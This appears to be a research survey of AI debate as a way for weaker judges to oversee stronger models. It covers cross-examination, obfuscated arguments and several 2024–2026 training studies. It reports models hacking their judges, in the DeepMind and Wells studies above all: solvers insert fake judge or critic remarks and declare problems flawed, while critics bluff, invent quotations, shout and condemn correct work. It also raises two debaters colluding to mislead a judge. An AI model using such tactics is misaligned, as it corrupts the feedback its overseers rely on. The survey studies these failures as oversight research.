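*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in 2019 on how judges can get correct answers from experts who know more than they do. In tests with human debaters, dishonest ones could make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The team addressed this with a form of cross-examination, which *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, sets out as a rule for trained models. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organiser saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the debate after that point, and quote its replies to the judge.

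Suppose a debater claims that an octahedron has eight corners and, when challenged, says that by "corners" it meant faces. The saved copy has no reason to prefer that meaning. If it describes a corner as a point where edges meet, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which lets the opponent attack the false one, or risk contradicting itself. Making the liar name its digit before the first pixel is revealed serves the same purpose. In debate, each side can argue for its own reading of two conflicting statements, whereas cross-examination outside debate left the trainer to work out which was false.

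The rule did not help against arguments with an error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater says that it is a product of smaller primes and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factors, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims about $X$ must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors, and factoring the number is intractable. The dishonest debater can likewise say that a step in the honest proof must be wrong, without saying which.

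Although a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, the team's debaters built similar arguments for all of the physics questions they were studying. They repeatedly added a claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. This produced a long argument with a few false steps and no sign of where they were. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random misses it 99% of the time, and the opponent may not be able to find it either. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small compared with the computation available in training, or that fail only if they contain many errors.

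The prime-counting game avoids this because Bob knows which half is wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the general difficulty this way: the dishonest side has an easy strategy that leaves the honest side with a much harder problem. A later design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to remove that imbalance, but its guarantee holds only if tiny changes in the probabilities of the individual claims don't affect the conclusion.

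### From quoting stories to solving problems

Early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debaters who had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show verified quotations from it to a judge who had not read it. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability.

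In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on such a reading task. Language models acting as judges answered more questions correctly when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade the judge didn't produce this improvement. This is evidence that competition makes persuasion more informative, at least when there is a text to quote. But the experimenters assigned one debater to the wrong answer, so they measured the judge's accuracy, not whether the debaters' own answers improved. Also, the judge couldn't see the story, so a debater could help just by finding the relevant passage. A judge who can read the whole problem and solution doesn't need that kind of help.

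The word "debate" also covers a cooperative method with no judge. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model read each other's solutions and revise their own, then trained the model to prefer solutions that agreed with the final majority. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH from 22.9% to 46.0%, with responses limited to 256 tokens. The training did not reward copies for finding flaws, so the method belongs with the majority-vote training described earlier and has the same weakness when the copies make the same mistake.

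### One model as solver and critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested adversarial training at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME. A single policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both roles under different prompts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model with fixed weights that could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the policy for most of training.

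In each debate, the solver reasons privately and then writes a solution that the others can see. The critic reads it, also reasons privately, and writes a critique. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If a share $r$ of the votes goes to the solver, the solver receives a reward of $r$ and the critic receives $1-r$. For example, if six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment, and a critic that exceeds it receives a penalty proportional to the excess. In one variant, the solver also writes a rebuttal before the judge decides, under the same kind of limit, and the rebuttal receives the same reward as the solution.

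In these debates, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key only to measure accuracy. They used it to set the reward only in separate experiments, such as an RLVR run for comparison. No model in the debate was given the right answer, and the solver never trained on a corrected solution. The baseline was the same training without a critic, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

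The formula for faulty checkers shows how a critic could help. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 90% of persuasive wrong ones. In the earlier notation, $\rho^+=0.9$ and $\rho^-=0.1$, so the factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is zero and the reward provides no information about correctness. If critiques reduce acceptance to 80% for right solutions and 30% for wrong ones, the factor rises to 0.5. The critic helps only if its objections lower the acceptance rate of wrong solutions more than that of right ones. If it persuades the judge to reject everything, the factor is zero again.

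To track this during training, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which equals the same factor multiplied by a correction:

$$\text{MCC}=(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{s(1-s)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are right, and $s$ is the share that the judge accepts. Perfect verdicts score 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. A judge that accepts all 75 right answers and 24 of the wrong ones is correct 76% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.17.

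### How far the critic held off reward hacking

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| What sets the solver's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
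| Judge after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, a gain of two points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also consider the peak less important than what happens after it. Someone who trains a model without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and they can't tell from the reward in the run with the judge alone, because it keeps rising.

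When trained before the judge alone, the solver developed crude exploits. It began inserting fake remarks attributed to the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same tricks.

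Debate needed a learning rate four times lower to stay stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answers, so some of the delay in reward hacking could come from slower training. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so comparing them doesn't test this possibility. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though. Kenton and colleagues also paired solvers and critics from different points in training and found that the solver stopped improving consistently after about 40% of the steps, and the critic after about 25%.

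Two other results suggest that hacking a judge is easy to learn. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, training with the answer key fitted those problems quickly but did worse on new ones. Training with the judge alone also generalised worse, but its reward on new problems fell less, plausibly because a trick that works on the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical method applies to only a few. Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic also failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered the peak.

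A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its verdicts were most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. Training with both made the solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique. A judge that can't check the mathematics apparently depends more on the critique and rebuttal.

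In another test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes openly, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training with or without a critic removed this behaviour, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. Solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. The paper treats this as a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a habit from earlier training. Debate also relies on both sides trying to win, and two models that already shared a hidden aim could agree to mislead the judge.

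### Critics that bluff and nitpick

The judge favoured length, so in preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. According to the paper of the same title, this is the probable outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented the collapse here, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

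Even short critiques were often poor. Some correctly identified steps the solver had skipped. Others complained about the wording of the problem, for instance that it didn't say whether the numbers were real or complex. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations, claimed the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capitals. The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded. It behaved the same way when the prompt simply asked for the strongest case against the solver.

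This happens because the critic earns $1-r$ whether or not the solution is right. Suppose the judge accepts a right solution 90% of the time if the critic confirms it and 85% of the time if the critic raises a quibble. Confirming the solution earns 0.10 on average and quibbling earns 0.15, so training favours quibbling regardless of the prompt.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept much of this, since a user gets only the solver's first answer and never sees a critique. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible, guilty or not, and they would count debate as working even if the critic lied, provided the solver's answers improved. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the solver learns only from verdicts. If the critic's lies succeed as often against right solutions as against wrong ones, the solver has no incentive to get the answer right. They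 concede that the shouting was closer to judge hacking than to advocacy.

The team also trained the critic on its own, against fixed solutions and with rewards based on the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the critic can often tell whether a solution is right without being able to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. The task also differs from ordinary debate, because this critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

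### Rising accuracy under a failing judge

In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as solver and critic on the harder problems in MATH, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Accuracy on new problems rose throughout training, and the debate runs' final accuracy fell between that of training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. But the results for the judge were less reassuring than in Kenton and colleagues' study. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the version with two critiques, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the same thing happened more slowly.

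The solver's accuracy can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic leads the judge to accept only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is then just 0.08, but a right solution is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the solver still gains by being right. If the judge rejects both equally often, the solver can no longer learn from the verdicts which solutions are right. The judge evidently kept accepting right solutions more often than wrong ones in Wells and colleagues' runs, but not in DeepMind's runs with unlimited critiques.

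Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to task difficulty. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most solutions to them, and they think this is why the other team limited its responses to 768 tokens. If so, some of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning to write shorter solutions to problems the model could already solve, rather than from new mathematical ability. Easy problems also give an honest critic few chances to win. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most about one debate in twenty, and it can win more only by bluffing. Even at its best, DeepMind's solver got a quarter of the problems wrong, so its critic had real errors to find.

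Other differences point the same way. Wells and colleagues let their critics write several times the 150 words, and their judge was an older, weaker model. DeepMind's critic also bluffed more when its judge was weakened. Too many things varied at once to tell which mattered most, and Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single random seed. An experiment that kept the same models and changed only the difficulty of the problems would help show how much difficulty matters.

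### What an untrained critic contributes

Training tends to corrupt the critic, so it helps to know how useful a critic is before any training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its solution unopposed. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so no model had to defend a view it thought false.

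The team scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
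| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing false approvals is more valuable for training than reducing false rejections, because rewarding a mistake is worse than withholding a reward from a correct solution.

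Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't separate their effects, and it covered only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account, adds mathematics problems and emphasises that the judge needs a minimum level of ability. This fits the three programming pairs in the table, where only the most capable judge benefited, but the puzzle judges benefited from critiques even though they could solve few of the puzzles themselves.

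Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable to a single critique, which agrees with DeepMind's result for a rebuttal before the normal judge.

Gould and colleagues (2026), in a study for the research group Arcadia Alignment, asked whether the critic needs to improve along with the solver. They imitated training by selection. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. If $N$ solutions are ranked by score, with the best at rank $N$, drawing $n$ of them at random with replacement and keeping the best selects the one at rank $i$ with probability

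$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the top solution gets a probability of 18% and the top five together get 65%. Reversing the ranking in the same formula strengthens the critic by favouring the critiques that lower the solver's score most. The experimenters can thus increase the pressure on either side separately without changing any weights.

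On the programming problems, when there was no critic, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, so even this mild selection pressure exploited the judge's errors. Adding a critic reversed the decline. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks, though the team can't rule out a small benefit from stronger critics, because selecting so narrowly from a fixed pool makes the estimates noisy. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt accuracy in formal proof.

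DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest the opposite. Debates with a fixed outside model as critic did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that solver and critic have to train together. The two findings may be compatible. Selection is limited to what Sonnet already writes and is applied to each problem separately, so it can't develop a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. Over thousands of updates, a solver can find such a trick and learn to get it past a fixed critic. The Arcadia Alignment debaters also wrote without private reasoning, and their critics often raised several false objections before a real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt them. A critic that could reason privately might gain more from selection, and a fixed copy of DeepMind's own policy might have been a better critic than the outside models.
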